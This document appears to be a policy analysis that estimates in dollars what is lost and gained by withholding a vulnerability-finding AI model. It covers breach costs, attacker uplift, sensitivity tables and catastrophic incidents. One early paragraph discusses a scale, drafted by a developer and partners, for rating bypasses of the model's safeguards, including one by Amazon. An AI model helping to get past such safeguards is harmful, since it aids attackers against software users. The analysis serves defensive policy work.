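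Distrust is another lasting harm. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five senators warned that customers who can't predict whether a US model will stay available will make plans that don't depend on it, perhaps by adopting Chinese models. They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the June order. But share prices rise for many reasons, and moving to Chinese open-weight models would not necessarily make software less secure. The clearer danger is that a firm won't rely on the best model for its repair work because the model could suddenly become unavailable.

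Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, have since drafted a scale for judging such bypasses. It scores how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the method works on, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could learn the method. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's bypass would probably have received that rating. The scale uses the next-best tool as its baseline, as does the estimate of attacker uplift. But it doesn't measure what defenders lose when a developer blocks the method, so a government that used it alone could still approve a repair that does more harm than the bypass.

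### Why the gap may leave no trace

The 18-day shutdown was too short to have a visible effect on the number of published CVEs. Suppose the two models would have supplied 10% of all findings, nobody used a substitute, and firms publish flaws evenly over the 90 days after finding them. Losing 18 days of those findings would reduce the number of publications by at most 2% at any time. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks published about 60% more serious flaws in July than in June, so a 2% drop would not be noticeable. Teams could also run the postponed searches in July, and many had enough confirmed flaws waiting for repair to keep them busy during the shutdown.

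Attack records may not show the loss either, because a delay can create an expected loss even if no attack occurs. If the shutdown delayed the repair of the flaw in the running example by 18 days, the expected loss was about $250,000. For 100 equally dangerous flaws, it would be about $25 million, yet there would still be a 61% chance that attackers found none of them during the delay.

Dated internal records from the partner organisations would be more useful. They would show how many flaws each team confirmed per day before, during and after the shutdown, by date of discovery instead of publication. They would also show which model each team used while the shutdown lasted. If the daily number fell and then rose above its old level in July, the teams had mostly postponed their work; if it only returned to that level, they had lost some of it. Logs from customers' repair tools could show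 whether fixes slowed when Fable 5 went offline, and whether the new classifier slowed them again after the model returned.

The partial restoration also allows a small comparison, because some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June while similar partners waited at least four more days. Any difference between the two groups' findings over those days would indicate what Mythos 5 added to the tools the waiting group still had. Four days is a short period, and the government may have chosen organisations with urgent work, so the comparison would need many partners and their records from before 12 June.

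## A worked estimate in money

The evidence so far gives a rough range for every term of the formula except L, the average loss per exploited flaw. L is hard to choose because a flaw has several prices, and most of them don't measure the harm it could do.

### Four prices for a flaw

The easiest prices to find are bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who report flaws privately. Google paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 40 real flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. The best agent at detection found five, worth $3,720 in total. Another agent repaired 36 of the 40, but the bounties credited to it came to $14,422, less than half of the largest single bounty in the set. A bounty only has to be high enough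 to attract reports, and the company's customers have no say in the amount, so it is a poor measure of their losses.

Brokers pay far more for working exploits. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for one into Chrome. Buyers expect exclusive, reliable and hard-to-detect access for these prices, which often requires several flaws. The prices reflect what the buyer hopes to gain, and the victim's loss can be much larger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives one estimate in which a successful ransomware attack does $0.8 million of harm but earns the criminals $165,000.

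A third price is the cost of finding the flaw. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 in model fees. An expert who charged $100 to $250 an hour and needed a month per flaw would cost $16,000 to $40,000 per flaw. This price shows what a defender saves by using the model instead of another method. It is unrelated to harm, since a flaw in code no attacker can reach may take just as long to find.

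Only the expected loss from attacks measures social value, because it includes the harm to everyone affected, weighted by the chance that the harm occurs. But the cost of finding a flaw without the model limits how much is lost by withholding it. If $30,000 of expert time would have found the same flaw just as soon, a company without the model loses at most $30,000, not $1 million.

### What attacks cost

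The best recent loss data come from insurers. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined about 70,000 US claims for incidents from 2019 to October 2025. About 38,000 of those claims had recorded losses.

| Claims | Half exceeded | Top 2.5% exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| All claims with losses | $83,000 | $5 million |
| Firms with revenue under $25 million | $38,000 | $1 million |
| Firms with revenue over $250 million | $283,000 | $22 million |
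| Attacks and failures in the software supply chain | $253,000 | $100 million |

Verizon deliberately doesn't publish the average, but says it is in the seven figures, which makes it at least 12 times the median. Multiplying the number of victims by the median would therefore miss most of the damage. The figures are also minimums, because they omit uninsured losses and harm to reputation, and policy limits cap the largest claims.

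Other sources give much higher typical losses because they cover different incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median at almost $3 million for publicly reported incidents, which tend to be serious enough to lead to a lawsuit or require a report. IBM's widely quoted figure of $4.44 million, cited in Baker Donelson's *Ten Key Insights from IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), is an average rather than a median. Losses also tend to be higher at larger firms. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from firms with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger firms.

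All of these are losses per victim, while L is the loss per exploited flaw, and one flaw can have many victims. A rough conversion starts from the total. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that businesses lose about $200 billion a year to theft, extortion and the cost of responding. If the 31% of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw cause 31% of these losses, they cost $62 billion a year. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, so the average is about

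0.31 × $200 billion / 884 ≈ $70 million

The estimate of $70 million per flaw would equal 70 victims at $1 million each. Uncertainty in the worldwide total alone puts the estimate anywhere from $14 million to $140 million. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out lost business and stolen intellectual property, and including them would raise the estimate.

### The software and the inputs

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It covers the products of the 13 Glasswing firms in Mosk's study and compares two policies. The developer either withholds a Mythos-class model from everyone, including these firms, for six months and then releases it, or releases it to everyone on the first day. If the developer withholds it, the firms use the next-best model in the meantime, and the fixes that depend on the withheld model come six months late.

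| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra valid flaws (N) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share fixed (f) | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of machines with the fix installed (u) | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Attackers' uses per flaw per year | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Chance of use in six months (a) | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Loss per exploited flaw (L) | $5 million | $35 million | $100 million |

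The middle value of N comes from Mosk's estimate that access raised disclosures by 63% beyond the effect of Opus 4.6. For 13 firms that each published 29 flaws a month, this is about 1,400 extra flaws in six months. Vendors usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so if the firms fixed 70% of the extra flaws they confirmed, they confirmed about 2,000. The high value matches the version of the estimate that gives more weight to firms with many flaws. The low value is based on the assumption that other AI tools explain much of the increase.

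The middle value for the attackers' rate is 0.15 rediscoveries a year multiplied by 2.4%, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws from before the launch that attackers had used by October 2026. The low and high values use 0.06 and 0.5 rediscoveries a year. The middle rate is much lower than the 0.1 a year in the one-flaw example, which assumed attackers would certainly use the flaw if they found it. The 2.4% may be too low, because attackers are more likely to use a flaw they went looking for than a published one, or too high, because many of those who rediscover flaws are defenders.

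The middle value of L is $35 million, half of the $70 million average, assuming attackers could have done the other half of the damage another way. The low value uses the bottom of the range, $14 million, and assumes they could have done more of the damage another way, while the high value uses the top, $140 million, and assumes they could have done less.

### The gross loss

Multiplying the inputs one at a time gives the following results.

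| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed (N × f) | 400 | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Equivalent number removed from every machine (× u) | 260 | 1,120 | 3,600 |
| Exploited flaws prevented (× a) | 0.13 | 2.24 | 21.6 |
| Gross loss from withholding (× L) | $0.65 million | $78.4 million | $2,160 million |

The middle result is about $39,000 for each extra valid flaw, which is far more than the model's fees for finding it and close to the upper estimate for a month of expert work. Companies could therefore afford to have people look for some of these flaws instead, but finding 2,000 flaws would take 167 years of expert time, so they could not replace the model within six months.

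The high result is more than 3,000 times the low one because the uncertainties multiply. The results can be checked against the observed number of zero-days at the 13 firms, which was about four a month, or 24 in six months. The middle case would have prevented 9% of them, too few to notice in Mosk's data, and the high case would have prevented 90%, which is barely consistent with the data. The high case also requires all five inputs to be at their high values at once, so it should be treated as a limit rather than a likely outcome.

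### Subtracting the attacker uplift

Attackers used about 6.5 of the firms' newly published flaws a month, or 39 over six months. Suppose a public release would raise that number by 10%, with a range of 2% to 20%. This is the range that Anterola and colleagues assume for the increase in attack attempts, though their comparison is with a world without AI. The attacker uplift that withholding prevents is then

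39 × 0.10 × $35 million = $136.5 million

and the net cost of withholding is

$78.4 million − $136.5 million = −$58.1 million

Withholding therefore does more good than harm with the middle inputs. The calculation slightly overstates the uplift, because some of the 39 flaws would no longer be available to attackers if defenders had the model. Correcting this would bring the net cost to about −$50 million.

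A separate calculation from worldwide losses shows how easily the net value of withholding can change sign. Anterola and colleagues' figures imply that public access to Mythos Preview would add $12 billion a year in losses beyond what GPT-5.5 would add, or $6 billion over half a year. If 31% of that involves exploited flaws, and 13.6% of those flaws are in the Glasswing firms' products, as in Mosk's data, the added losses from flaws in these products are about $253 million. With the lower figure of $3 billion a year, based on Mythos Preview's earlier test result, they are $63 million, and withholding has a net cost of about $15 million.

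### Which inputs reverse the sign

In the table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a positive number means withholding does more harm than good.

| Input | Net cost at the low value | Net cost at the high value | Value at which the net cost is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra valid flaws | −97 | +20 | About 3,500 |
| Share fixed | −92 | −25 | None |
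| Share installed | −73 | −48 | None |
| Chance of use in six months | −117 | +99 | 0.35% |
| Loss per exploited flaw | −8 | −166 | None |
| Attacker uplift | +51 | −195 | 5.7% |

Changing any one of three inputs can reverse the sign of the result: the number of extra flaws, the chance that attackers use them, or the attacker uplift. Better repair cannot, because withholding would stay slightly ahead in this calculation even if defenders fixed every extra flaw. The loss per exploited flaw affects the size of the result but not its sign, because it multiplies both sides equally.

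Smaller changes can also reverse the sign when combined. The net cost is −$19 million if there are 3,000 extra flaws instead of 2,000, or if the chance of use is 0.3% instead of 0.2%. With both changes, it is +$40 million.

The calculation favours withholding in one respect, because it counts only flaws that defenders would find sooner. A model that also wrote patches for known flaws, or helped owners detect intruders, would prevent other losses. Preventing the losses from only 1.7 more of the 39 exploited flaws, about 4%, would bring the middle result to zero.

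Vetted access changes the result much more than any of these adjustments. If the 13 firms have the model and the public does not, nearly all of the $78 million gross loss on their software disappears, while most of the protection against attackers remains. The loss then falls on excluded firms. A vendor the size of a well-known Chinese technology firm, with Opus 4.6 as its fallback, would miss about 18 published flaws in six months. With the same middle inputs, that costs

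18 × 0.80 × 0.002 × $35 million ≈ $1 million

About 78 such vendors would together lose as much as the 13 large firms lose in the middle case. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that excluded firms fall behind in productivity, which an estimate of attack losses does not include.

### Rare, very large incidents

A single worldwide incident could cost more than all the ordinary attacks in this calculation combined. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied more than 150 incidents from 2020 to 2024 that each affected at least two insured organisations. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for losses and found that incident sizes were consistent with a power law, with incidents becoming about 5.5 times rarer for each tenfold increase in size.

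In such a distribution, larger events contribute more to the average than smaller ones, because loss grows faster than frequency falls. The table divides each event's size by the average wait that Henderson and colleagues estimate.

| Loss of at least | Average wait | Loss divided by wait |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion a year |
| $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion a year |
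| $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion a year |
| $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion a year |

The last column keeps growing, so the average loss is infinite unless something limits the size of an event. Something probably does, as when companies not yet hit by the NotPetya attack of 2017 switched off their computers. The data also can't rule out distributions with smaller extremes, and the estimated wait for a $200 billion event has a standard deviation of more than 600 years.

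Past incidents may also understate the danger. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that they come mainly from criminals seeking profit, who have little reason to destroy the systems everyone depends on. The worst outcomes would come from attackers who want destruction, and how often they will succeed is hard to estimate from records of ordinary crime. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* includes a scenario in which about 100 million people lose power for roughly a week, which would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

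An analyst should report these events separately, because adding them to L would hide the assumption that matters most, which is how releasing the model changes their probability. Henderson and colleagues estimate about a 0.24% chance of a $200 billion event in six months, for an expected loss of $485 million. If releasing the model raised that chance by 12%, withholding would prevent another $58 million of expected losses, doubling its advantage in the middle case. If earlier fixes lowered the chance by 12% instead, the advantage would disappear, and no one can currently measure a change that small in the chance of an event that has never happened.

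### Several flaws in one attack, and attackers who switch

An analyst who adds up losses flaw by flaw can count the same damage more than once. Suppose an attacker needs three browser flaws to take over a computer and does $30 million of damage with them. Fixing any one of the three stops the attack, so the analyst might credit each fix with $30 million. If defenders fix all three, the sum is $90 million, although they prevented only $30 million of damage. The analyst should count the attack once, or assign $10 million to each flaw.

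The $70 million average avoids this error because it is total losses divided by the number of exploited flaws. An analyst who instead assigned every flaw the average cost of a breach would make the error. Estimates of attacker uplift have a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that stolen login details can lead to a ransomware attack on a large company, but they add the two kinds of loss as if they were unrelated.

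Attackers' ability to switch between flaws causes a different kind of overcounting. Suppose attackers know ten flaws in a firewall, each of which lets them do the same $50 million of damage. Fixing nine prevents almost no damage because the attackers can use the tenth, yet valuing each fix separately would give $450 million. Fixing the last flaw prevents the full $50 million, but only if the attackers have no other way in. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* lists alternatives, such as stolen passwords, bribed insiders and phishing, that can be cheaper than developing a new exploit. An analyst should therefore group flaws that give the same access and estimate how much harder or less successful the attack becomes when defenders fix the whole group.

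The middle case assumes that switching halves the value of both a prevented attack and an added one. Halving the value of an added attack is reasonable because a gang that uses the new model may replace attacks it would have made by phishing. But the two discounts need not be equal. If attackers could not switch after a fix, the gross loss would double to $157 million and withholding would have a net cost of $20 million. If the attacks made possible by the model replaced no others, the uplift would double to $273 million and the net cost would be −$195 million. Changing the discount for switching can therefore reverse the sign of the net cost, while changing the loss per exploited flaw cannot if that loss is the same on both sides.

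### The records that would narrow the range

The most useful records concern the three inputs that can reverse the sign of the estimate. To narrow the range for N, laboratories would have to compare the withheld model fairly with the next-best one and publish how many accepted flaws each found and how many both found. The sixteen figures that *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* recommends for reports of AI searches include accepted findings, the hours spent checking them and the cost of failed runs, but not the overlap between models.

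Vendors could narrow the estimate of the attackers' rate by publishing when they confirmed each finding, when they fixed it and whether anyone else reported it in between. Attacks are too rare to measure the rate directly, but rediscoveries are common enough to count. If 2,000 confirmed flaws waited six months for a fix, outsiders would rediscover about 60 at the low rate, 145 at the middle rate and 440 at the high rate. A year of records from a few large vendors could be enough to distinguish these cases. Vendors would also need to search old logs for signs that attackers had used a flaw before its discovery.

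Attacker uplift is the hardest to measure. The release would break even at an uplift of 5.7%, or about two extra exploited flaws in six months, but chance alone can move a count of 39 by about 12 either way. Estimates of worldwide losses are too uncertain to help. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking instead for direct signs of AI use, such as AI-generated code in malware. Security agencies could publish the share of investigated attacks with such signs, along with the flaws each attack used, any other ways the attackers got in, and the victims' losses. Laboratories could add which models the attackers used, where they can tell from their own logs.
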